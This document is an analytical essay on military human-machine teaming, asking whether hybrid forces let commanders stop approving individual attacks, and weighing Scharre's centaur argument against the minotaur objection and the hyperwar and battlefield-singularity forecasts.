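# Whether Combining Humans and Machines in War Allows the Human to Be Removed from the Loop

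## What a hybrid force is, and what removing the human would mean

Armed forces are building units in which people and armed, partly autonomous machines fight together. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability.

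In a typical drone strike in Ukraine, a commander still decides whether to attack. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a person must keep making that decision, or whether a force that combines people and machines can at some point leave the attack to the machines. Much of the disagreement is about words, because they mean different things by "autonomous", "the loop" and "removing the human".

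### Two meanings of "hybrid"

The think-tank CNAS notes that Frank Hoffman, a fellow of the US National Defense University, coined the term "hybrid warfare". He used it for wars in which one side mixes regular and irregular means, such as uniformed troops with guerrillas, terrorism and crime, whether or not that side has robots.

In a hybrid man-machine force, people and partly autonomous machines carry out one combat task together, even in an entirely regular war. Western militaries mostly call this human–machine teaming. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a military process with a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. Its example is an operator who sends a drone into contested airspace under specific rules of engagement, which limit what the drone does by setting when it may use force. The drone classifies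 targets without the operator's help, and its results change what the operator does next. Artillery has no such effect on its crew, who know what the gun can do and get no new information from it that they must take into account.

Kaushal and colleagues distinguish teaming from full autonomy, by which they mean systems that make decisions with no human intervention beyond design and initiation. But they point out that removing one link between a human and a machine leaves the team in place and changes which tasks the people do and which the machines do.

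A force can remain hybrid as a whole even if one of its machines carries out a ten-minute attack with no human involved. An argument that the force needs people therefore does not show that each attack needs a human.

### The targeting cycle

An attack comes near the end of a process called the targeting cycle. The cycle begins when a commander sets an aim, such as keeping a shipping lane open. The force then searches for possible targets, using radar or cameras, for example. It has to identify what it finds, such as whether a shape on the water is a missile boat or a fishing boat, and determine whether the law and the commander's orders permit an attack on it. The force chooses a target from those that qualify, along with a weapon and a moment to attack, and weighs the harm it expects to civilians nearby. Then it attacks. A single attack on one target or group of targets is called an engagement.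 Last, someone assesses the result, and the cycle starts again. A boat that is still afloat may need a second attack, though perhaps not if it has turned back.

The American colonel John Boyd reduced combat to a similar loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. He held that the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

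Machines can take over the steps of the cycle one at a time, and to some extent they already have. CSIS describes target-recognition and navigation software as routine in Ukraine. Few people object when a machine finds things, but they begin to object when it chooses what to attack. It is therefore not very informative to say that a weapon "uses AI" or "has autonomy" without saying at which step.

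### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot attack until that person approves the engagement. The small first-person-view drones used in the war in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, normally work this way. CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting a target with one of these drones, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the engagement.

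A person is *on the loop* when the machine attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It detects, tracks and fires at targets without waiting for an order, but the crew can make it hold fire.

People are *out of the loop* when, after a machine is activated, nobody approves its engagements or can stop them. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that flies to an area, detects enemy radar transmitters there and dives onto them. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. If that is right, autonomous weapons have existed for more than thirty years, though the Harpy attacks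 only one narrow class of target, radars that reveal their position by transmitting.

The evidence for newer and less narrow weapons is weaker. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian drone that entered service in February 2025 and can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control. CSIS writes in one passage of its paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". A cautious reading is that the V2U flies without an operator, but its ability to pick targets well without one is unproven.

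### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons using different terms, which much of the public debate has borrowed. They come from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version to November 2012. The definitions that follow are from the January 2023 reissue, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days.

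An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage.

The department's definition also counts an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* as an autonomous weapon, though people sometimes place it between autonomous weapons and other weapons. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

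A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, the weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A "specific target group" has to be a particular group, such as a flight of aircraft or a formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank.

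Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is rough because approving an engagement and selecting a target can happen at different times. An operator may select a column of tanks at noon, and a weapon may reach it twenty minutes later. If nobody checks again before the attack, the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive, but whether a human was "in the loop" at the moment of the attack depends on how long one thinks an approval lasts. The department also excludes mines from the directive, although nobody selects the particular vehicle that sets one off.

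The department's definitions also overlap, because they class a weapon as autonomous by what it can do but as semi-autonomous by what people intend it to do. A drone that can pick its own targets meets both definitions if the force using it intends it to strike only targets an operator has picked. In practice the department goes by the intention, so a weapon that nobody intends to use autonomously does not need the special approval by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need.

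### Where the definitions blur

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. A pilot sees an enemy ship on radar, beyond the horizon, and fires. The missile flies towards the ship's predicted position, where its seeker switches on and searches a patch of sea that engineers call the acquisition basket. The missile then homes on what the seeker finds there. If another vessel has entered the basket in the meantime, the seeker may pick out that vessel instead of the ship the pilot selected.

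The Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker activates. This rule is sensible, but it makes the classification depend on a probability and on how the crew uses the missile. The same missile, with no change to its hardware, would select its target without an operator if it were fired at a stretch of water where someone only suspected there were ships.

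A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving onto a target, makes the difficulty worse because it enlarges the basket. A drone that searches a valley for an hour will encounter things that nobody had in mind at launch, which is much less likely for a seeker that sweeps one patch of sea for a few seconds.

Existing loitering munitions cover the whole range of autonomy. Operators steered earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, when it could pursue the selected target even after losing the data link. Those versions were semi-autonomous under any definition. Just Security describes the Altius, built by the American company Anduril, as able to run the entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the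 final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The same aircraft can therefore fall into either class, depending on the procedure its owner adopts.

Whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone has operated autonomously is disputed. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM rejects this. An outside observer can hardly settle the matter, because a drone attacking a target that someone selected earlier looks the same from the ground as one attacking a target it found itself.

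Just Security adds a case that would be difficult even for a force with perfect records. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The article finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may hunt them down one by one, though the directive's exclusion of mere types suggests one. If the drones can tell these tanks from others of the same model, they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they cannot, they are attacking a type of tank within an area, and have become autonomous during the mission without anyone deciding that they should.

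In all these cases the weapon that strikes is also the machine that might choose the target. In a hybrid force, one machine can choose the target and another can strike it. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is itself an autonomous weapon if it does this without an operator, even though it fires nothing. The proposal would widen the directive considerably. It is logical because the department's definition depends on who selects the target and does not specify what kind of machine does the selecting. It would also prevent a force from calling all its drones semi-autonomous on the ground that each strikes only what it has been told to strike, when the instructions come from a program.

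### Three things a human can lose

"Taking the human out of the loop" can mean that people lose any of three powers: *approval*, the power to authorize each engagement before it happens; *veto*, the power to stop an engagement that the machine has begun; and *direction*, the power to set the machine's goal and the limits within which it works.

Losing the veto is not new, since no gunner can call back a shell. Hardly anyone concludes that artillery removed the human from war, because a person picked the target moments before firing. The veto becomes important when nobody has approved the attack. A ship's crew with a Phalanx in automatic mode has given up approval but kept the veto. A crew that launches a Harpy has given up both but kept direction, because it decides where and when to send the drone and knows what kind of object the drone will attack.

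A force that lost human direction would have machines fighting for a purpose that no person gave them, or without limits on place, time and target. None of the weapons above comes close to this. Full autonomy, as Kaushal and colleagues describe it, still involves people at the design and initiation stages. CSIS wants American forces to move towards much more autonomy, but with a person still giving the machine its goal.

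Human direction can weaken, however, when orders are broad. An order to hit radars of one type, in one square of the map, for the next hour leaves the machine little to decide. A commander who orders it only to keep the strait open lets it decide nearly everything, and so hands over much of the direction while formally keeping it.

The open dispute is about whether a human must approve a machine's actions. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their June account. The drafters say that humans initiate actions at present, but they anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would no longer approve those actions but could still veto them. The drafters also write that the speed of future war and the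 progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would remove the veto too. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be right, because the official was describing current practice, not the future systems the drafters anticipate.

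The veto is also disputed, because people who give up approval usually offer the veto as the remaining safeguard. A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it and a working link to send it over. People therefore dispute approval everywhere, the veto wherever time is short or a link can fail, and direction hardly at all.

Much of the diplomatic and legal debate uses the standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires that people have real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. Its supporters define the standard in several competing ways.

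### Five aircraft over a strait

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare views on what should happen when approval and veto fail. The US Army is seeking formations of this general kind. On 1 October 2026, its leadership called for faster fielding of "manned-unmanned teaming" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

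One crewed aircraft leads four armed uncrewed aircraft over a strait. A commander on shore has given them the aim of stopping enemy missile boats from reaching a convoy. The commander allows the four to attack only missile boats, only inside a marked stretch of water, and only during the next ninety minutes. Ferries and fishing boats use the same water. Each uncrewed aircraft has the sensors and software to find, identify, select and attack a boat alone, but at takeoff the plan keeps a human in the loop: the pilot of the crewed aircraft sees every proposed target on a screen and accepts or refuses it.

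After take-off, before the pilot has accepted any target, the enemy jams the data link. The pilot is still flying with the four aircraft and may be able to see the same boats from the cockpit, but can no longer send the aircraft orders or receive what they detect.

CSIS regards this dependence on a link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. What the four aircraft do next depends on how people programmed them before the flight. They could fly home, circle until the link returns, or go on to look for missile boats and attack them. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, the Department of Defense requires it to break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. Jamming rules out further input, so aircraft that cannot keep within the limits must break off. The requirement does not forbid an attack by aircraft that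 can keep within them, so whether it allows these four to attack depends on whether the commander meant the pilot's approval to be one of the limits.

The case would be easier if the pilot had approved a particular boat as a target just before the jamming began. An uncrewed aircraft that went on to sink that boat would be doing what a homing missile does. Ukraine's drones did something similar in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. Operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could use AI to continue if they lost the signal. Over the strait, nobody has selected a target. The disagreement is over whether the four aircraft may attack when no one can approve or veto the attack, acting on a direction that a person gave before the link failed and as part of a force that still has a pilot in it.

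## The view that the combination works because the human stays

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, has made the best-known case for keeping people in the force. He argues that people and machines fight better together than either does alone, and that this works because a person in the team keeps making judgments. He calls it *centaur warfighting*, after the half-man, half-horse creature of Greek myth, with the person as the head.

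The argument starts from the different abilities of people and machines. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) calls machine intelligence "brittle", meaning that a machine can outperform people at a narrow task and then fail badly when something happens that its programmers did not allow for. People are slower and less precise, but they can adapt to situations nobody planned for. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) adds that whether it is right to shoot often depends on what is happening around the target. He expects machines to remain worse than people at understanding this for the foreseeable future.

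This does not yet show that a team of human and machine has the strengths of both. A person who checks every shot adds judgment, but also delay and some mistakes. Whether the judgment outweighs the delay and mistakes depends on what the person does.

### Operator, fail-safe and moral agent

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in an attack. An *essential operator* does something the weapon cannot work without, such as holding a laser on a target so that a bomb can follow it. A *fail-safe* watches a weapon that could work alone and steps in if it malfunctions or circumstances change. A *moral agent* judges whether the use of force is appropriate.

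One person can have all three roles at once. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, two American F-15E aircraft tried to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130 at coordinates from headquarters. A crew member steers this weapon remotely through an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. The officer steered the weapon, noticed that the target was wrong, and decided that destroying a possible radar did not justify hitting a church.

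Scharre thinks machines can take over the operator's role fairly easily. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself to its target, and a crew with a link to it can still call off the attack. He considers the other two roles far harder to automate and would keep a person for those. That person would no longer have to fly or aim anything, but would still approve attacks and be able to veto them.

The church example also shows how much this depends on the equipment. The officer could spare the church only because he had a live picture, a working link and just enough time.

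Scharre's example of a working centaur is C-RAM, the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar-directed rapid-fire gun that protects American bases. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a "Do Not Engage Sector". Scharre writes that the system could in theory complete an engagement safely and lawfully with no further help. But an operator first verifies that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button authorizing the gun to destroy it.

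The software tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the person can react to something the designers did not foresee. A person also acts deliberately before each engagement, which makes it easier to say who is responsible. Scharre admits that the operator will not prevent every accident. But he points out that a person can stop the gun after a first wrong shot, while the software may not detect that it is firing at the wrong target.

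This last benefit is real, but it is a reason for a veto rather than for requiring approval, because an operator on the loop could also halt the gun after its first mistake. Requiring approval adds a chance to prevent that mistake. The value of that chance depends on how often operators refuse a shot the software proposes and how often they are right to refuse. C-RAM is also a morally easy case because it fires at munitions in flight, which have nobody on board. Its operator therefore acts mostly as a fail-safe and makes few moral judgments.

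Scharre thinks operators need more than a button. They need displays that give them the right information, training that makes them exercise judgment, and a culture that holds them responsible. He blames the lack of these for incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and cites a finding of "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Where attacks come too fast for an operator even to press a button, he accepts an operator on the loop. Navies have used Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system with such a mode, for decades, and have had accidents but no catastrophes.

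### Robert Work and the Third Offset

Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, made human-machine teams part of the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy. An offset here is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's larger numbers. Nuclear weapons gave the United States its first offset in the 1950s, and guided weapons and stealth gave it a second from the 1970s. By 2015 Russia and China had guided weapons too, and Work hoped that artificial intelligence and autonomy would provide a third.

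In November 2015 he spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) reports that the speech presented "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" as a centrepiece of the strategy. Collaboration meant that machines would help people decide. Combat teaming meant that crewed and uncrewed vehicles would fight together, as when the crew of an Apache helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone.

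At a Washington Post event in March 2016, Work said that the department would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for things that happen faster than a human can react, and gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples. Neither usually kills anyone, but his reason also covers a missile arriving at several times the speed of sound, which leaves hardly any time for a considered decision. The exception grows as weapons get faster, since human reaction times stay the same. Work was aware of the pressure this creates. Scharre's book quotes him asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines turned out to make faster decisions, even bad ones.

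### What happened to the chess centaurs

Scharre's main evidence that hybrid teams win came from chess. In his note on Work's speech, he wrote that hybrid teams were the best chess players and would also be the best in combat.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which a human player consults a chess program during the game. According to Scharre, the program catches blunders and tests possible moves, while the human sets the strategy, points the program towards promising lines and chooses the move. A looser format called freestyle allowed teams of several people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Team members said they had learned where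 they were better than their program, although the program was the stronger player overall.

Then the chess programs improved, and humans had less to contribute. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's observation that the human's part shrank from strategy to "quality control", which meant checking that the computer's moves fitted the human's plan. Scharre himself wrote in 2018 that a human adds nothing when there are only thirty to sixty seconds for a move, and may introduce errors. He expected that as computers advanced, the same would become true of slower games, and eventually of games of any length. By 2023 he thought chess had reached that point. He told the philosopher Robert Sparrow that with today's chess programs "the human just gets in the way", in a conversation published as the U.S. Army War College's *AI*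 (2023).

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation from synergy. A machine *augments* a human if the two together do better than the human alone. There is *synergy* only if the team does better than its stronger member, or P(H + A) > max{P(H), P(A)}, where P is performance, H the human and A the machine. Suppose a gunner identifies 80 targets out of 100 correctly, the software 95, and the gunner using the software 92. The software augments the gunner, but the force would do better using the software alone. Scharre's claim about centaurs requires synergy. The freestyle teams had it, but by his own account human-machine teams in chess no longer do.

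Shoresh's experiment gives some support to centaur teams, although no person played in it. He combined Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, a much stronger program that learned by playing against itself, and had another component choose between them. He found high potential for synergy, so even a far weaker partner can contribute. But he then trained a network with no chess expertise to recognize which partner had the advantage, and it did this better than the expert. If that result carries over, a team might benefit from human judgment while a machine decides when to use it.

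The chess centaur has declined, but there is good reason to expect the human to stay useful longer in a military one, because war is harder than chess for a machine. A chess player sees the whole board, the rules never change, and the opponent cannot disguise the pieces. Scharre makes much the same point when he says that a real adversary can do far more clever and nefarious things than a game allows. None of this is a reason to expect the human to stay useful forever.

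As a second answer, Scharre asks whether there are tasks that only humans *should* do, even if machines could do them. The chess comparison does not help answer this question, because nothing moral depends on a chess move. Since this argument does not rest on performance, its defenders have to be willing to keep the human even if the results are somewhat worse.

He also reports Kasparov's proposal that chess players now act as "shepherds", who pick the right program for each job and no longer play alongside it. In a military force, the equivalent would be a commander who still directs the machines, choosing which to send and for what purpose, but has given up approving their actions.

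### Aircraft that fly with a pilot

Air forces are now building teams of the kind Scharre described. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, two companies have built prototypes of an uncrewed jet meant to carry weapons and fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Software does most of the flying. Anduril said nobody steered its aircraft with a stick and throttle on its first flight.

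The fighter pilot is therefore supposed to give the uncrewed aircraft tasks and keep some say over their weapons, though how much is less clear. In May 2024, after flying in an AI-controlled fighter, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. Oversight could mean that a human must approve each shot, or only that a human can veto it.

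China is working on similar teams. Chinese commentators have suggested that the second crew member in the two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter could direct uncrewed aircraft. In November 2025 China's air force released footage of a GJ-11, an uncrewed stealth attack aircraft, flying alongside a J-20. The footage does not show who would approve a shot, and the second seat suggests at most that directing uncrewed aircraft is too much work for someone who also has to fly.

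### The minotaur objection

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, observe that promoters of projects that team humans with machines, including the US Air Force's Skyborg and Australia's Ghost Bat, almost always advertise them as making human warfighters more effective. They think that in many teams, people will instead work under the control, supervision or command of a machine. They call such a team a *minotaur*, after the mythical creature with a man's body and a bull's head.

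Sparrow and Henschke start, like Scharre, from what humans and machines each do well, but they divide the work differently. Machines are already good at calculating, planning and sorting data, but still bad at walking through mud or handling unfamiliar objects. So it is often easier to replace the person who decides than the person who carries things. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to ship and where to find it, and people fetch and pack it. Lorry drivers follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report on their driving. Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden this pattern from military planners, because the air is unusually easy for machines to move through. On land and at sea, people will still have to load guns, clear buildings and repair engines, while software ranks the targets.

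This change can happen without a general ordering it. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and it has asked industry for AI that detects targets and predicts what will happen next. The AI is officially an adviser, but people tend to defer to a machine that has usually been right, and a soldier who ignores a warning based on dozens of sensors may get comrades killed. Sparrow and Henschke argue that soldiers will in time treat the advice as an order. They suspect that this has already happened with C-RAM. If the operator is unlikely ever to contradict the software, they count the team as a minotaur, even if the human presses the button.

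They also dispute Scharre's point about context. In some areas every enemy tank, submarine or fighter aircraft may be a lawful target, and they think existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. The context can then make the decision easier for a machine.

Much of this is a forecast based on civilian work, and their claim about C-RAM is a suspicion, unsupported by any record of how operators behave. They also concede that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but a human officer may command the AI, and a government may set the aims of an army that an AI general leads. The objection still exposes a gap in the centaur argument. A minotaur force needs many people who are hard to replace, yet they may have no real power over what it attacks.

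Sparrow and Henschke find the idea of machines sending people to their deaths troubling, but they do not conclude that armies should refuse to use minotaurs. They think minotaurs will probably beat centaurs and save friendly lives, and that a commander who owes soldiers protection has reason to want both advantages.

### The replies

In the recorded conversation, Scharre hardly disputes that minotaurs are possible. He calls the image compelling and "kind of creepy", and takes it as a warning about what armed forces should avoid. He replies that people choose how to use a technology, and gives the example of facial recognition, which China and the United States use very differently. He adds that military professionals are among the most conservative people he has met on autonomy and do not want to give up their tasks. He also says the Pentagon talked about AI far more than it funded it, spending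 roughly one percent of its budget on it.

That figure is from 2023, before the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and slow adoption is weak protection anyway. Sparrow has better evidence of reluctance. He used to ask people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and hardly anyone said yes. But he doubts this reluctance will last against an enemy whose machines win. He also doubts that generals could take back command later, since they would lose the skill if they never fought real wars. He still opposes ever letting a machine's choice start a war.

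Scharre's position has changed. In 2015 he predicted that humans would stay in the loop because mixed teams win. In 2023 he recommended keeping humans in charge of certain decisions, while admitting that a country that fights less effectively could lose everything. A recommendation can be right even when the prediction behind it fails, but someone then has to say how much military disadvantage to accept for it.

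Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, defends the centaur for a different reason in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), though he does not address the minotaur argument. He argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may become morally "enmeshed" with them and feel responsible for attacks they did not choose. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots, held something like funerals for them, and in rare cases put themselves in danger to protect them. Alexander also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no remorse.

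Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration, and his nearest evidence comes from the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. One study he cites found no significant difference between their rates of mental-health diagnoses and those of pilots who fly in the cockpit. Those crews still take part in every step of an attack, so it is unclear whether people who launch autonomous weapons would be affected in the same way. His argument is a good reason to look after these operators, but it does not help to show that they are in control. The lorry driver feels responsible for something he could not prevent, and an operator could likewise feel guilty about a machine's choice without having had the power to change it.

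Supporters have also applied the centaur model to work other than firing weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies it to strategic planning, where staffs usually have much longer to think than a gun crew does. If the time limit that Scharre found in chess also holds in war, the human should remain useful longest in planning.

### The verdict on the five aircraft

Over the strait, Scharre's view implies that the pilot should go on accepting or refusing boats one at a time as long as some link survives, and that the designers should provide a narrow backup link. Scharre notes that jamming often degrades communications without cutting them off, and that approval needs very little bandwidth. A trained operator can tell a tank from a bus in a grainy 12-kilobyte image, and a link about as fast as a 1990s modem could send one every two seconds. A pilot flying with the four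 uncrewed aircraft is well placed to receive such images.

In the example, however, no signal gets through. Scharre allows a weapon to attack without a link if a person selected the target beforehand, but he considers this practical mainly for fixed targets, or for a moving target in a confined area with an easily recognized signature. The stretch of water is confined, but nobody has selected any boat in it, and ferries and fishing boats are there too. Work's exception does not apply either, because a boat crossing a strait is slow enough for a human to react to, and the pilot's problem is the lack of a connection. So the four aircraft should not search for targets to attack, but they can circle or fly home. If a boat fires on them, Scharre would probably let them shoot back in a limited and proportionate way.

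The convoy then has less protection than the machines could give it. Scharre grants that weapons that can hunt moving targets without a communications link would be useful, but he doubts that their value justifies the risk, since nobody could recall one that had failed or that the enemy had hacked or fooled. This is easier to accept in peacetime than aboard a ship in the convoy. If missile boats sink that ship while four armed aircraft circle nearby, people will have died because a pilot had to approve each target, and the next commander will have a strong reason to drop that rule.

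## The view that the combination is a step towards removing the human

Some writers expect commanders to stop requiring human approval for attacks in most kinds of fighting. They can accept that people and machines currently fight better together, but they see the team as a step towards machines that attack without that approval. Some of the work people do in the team may bring such machines closer.

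### Hyperwar

Thomas K. Adams set out an early version of this view in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He borrowed the term "human space" for the part of a battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. Almost all earlier fighting took place there, and even gunpowder weapons were used against enemies people could see or hear. With radar, crews began to fire at green shapes on a screen. Cruise missiles then flew missions that had previously needed a crew, and the Phalanx gun automated every step from searching for a target to checking whether it had hit. Adams expected munitions that could find and attack ground targets on their own to come next.

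The argument draws its force from the series having no obvious stopping point, but the series is a poor guide to dates. In mid-2000, the US Senate Armed Services Committee called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to fly without crews within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles to drive without them within fifteen. Adams counted this as a long step, but the armed forces missed both goals by a wide margin. Meeting them would not necessarily have removed the human from the loop, because a remote operator can still approve each shot from an uncrewed vehicle.

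In 2017 John R. Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, called the end point *hyperwar*. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their article's scenes of swarms of uncrewed weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and over computer networks, and making decisions in real time without people. Husain and Allen write elsewhere that the main effect would be "the minimization of human decision-making" in nearly all the work that fighting a war has involved until now. They expect this to come from several technologies together, including image recognition, small powerful computers on the weapon itself, fast networks and swarming. A drone that can recognize targets with its own onboard computer does not technically need to wait for a headquarters.

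Minimizing human decisions does not remove them entirely. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes hyperwar as a war in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent from Boyd's loop. The summary of a talk by Allen and Husain (2021), *AI Will Change War*, describes human control as shrinking over "most decisions". Both descriptions leave some decisions to people without specifying which. If people still decide whether to fight and for what, they still direct the war, though they have lost the power to approve actions and perhaps to veto them.

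### The battlefield singularity

Chinese military writers have a similar idea. According to Kania (2021), leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) believe that "informatised" warfare, which depends on information technology, is giving way to "intelligentised" warfare, in which artificial intelligence will be as critical to victory. Some of these writers expect a "battlefield singularity" (Kania, 2017), the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat (CNAS, 2017). Beyond that point, requiring a person to approve every attack would only slow the force down.

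CNAS added that the PLA might be less averse than other militaries to taking people out of the loop to gain an advantage. Western authors often repeat this, but it is a guess about future conduct. CNAS also noted that the PLA recognizes the value of human-machine collaboration and probably worries about keeping control.

Other studies of Chinese military writing suggest that the singularity is a minority view. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, from the American research organization CNA, finds that only a minority of Chinese writers expect machines to replace people completely, because of the extreme speed and complexity of future war. Others hold that machines cannot replace human ingenuity, creativity and flexibility. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* describes strategists who think the decisive edge will go to the side that better combines human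 creativity with machine calculation, a view similar to Scharre's on centaurs. Chinese theory therefore contains both views, and it does not settle what Chinese commanders would do.

### The side that waits

In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), David Petraeus, a retired American general and former director of the CIA, and his co-author Flanagan give the most specific recent statement of this view: "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

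Petraeus and Flanagan begin with Ukraine, where operators launch drones knowing that the enemy will probably jam or spoof the link within minutes. Success then depends on how well the software that takes over was programmed. They expect the next step to be "autonomy from launch", in which a machine would work independently from the start of the mission. It would coordinate with other machines, adapt to what it met, and choose among actions its commander had authorized. People would watch, and could reassign it or call it off while the link lasted. In time, commanders would mass such machines into formations the size of a platoon or a battalion.

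Autonomy from launch exists today only in a "fledgling form". By their count, thousands of drones can already pick out and hit a target without constant human control, but people steer millions of others. The view that the human will be removed is therefore a forecast that extends a trend seen in a small share of drones.

Petraeus and Flanagan expect machines to take over sensing, targeting, timing and striking, while human commanders still judge when to escalate and whether a strike helps or harms the political aim. These expectations partly conflict. If a formation strikes faster than anyone can intervene, a commander can't judge whether each strike is politically wise and can only judge a whole class of strikes beforehand.

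### From approval to absence

A force could reach this point without deciding to. An operator might approve targets for a machine that hunts missile boats. In the first month she refuses many of its proposals because it mistakes large fishing boats for missile boats. Each refusal identifies an image that the software got wrong. Engineers add these images to the examples the software learns from, and the next version makes the mistake less often, so her refusals help to make later ones unnecessary. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes this feedback as one of the few useful things a human reviewer still does, and adds that the errors reviewers catch are becoming rarer.

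*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how an operator turns from a decision-maker into a supervisor. The system filters and ranks information before she sees it, she has less time to think, and she questions the system less as it keeps performing well. The essay calls these effects measurable but reports no measurements.

At this stage she still approves every attack, but she may do so without checking it. The Cipher Brief gives two examples in which people in the loop had full authority to refuse but reportedly approved things without checking them. In the first, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli operators in Gaza used a system called Lavender to generate lists of targets, and under pressure to strike at a high pace they approved targets they had no time to verify. In the second, which involves no AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government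 cloud systems. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, it hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often did not understand the work they were approving.

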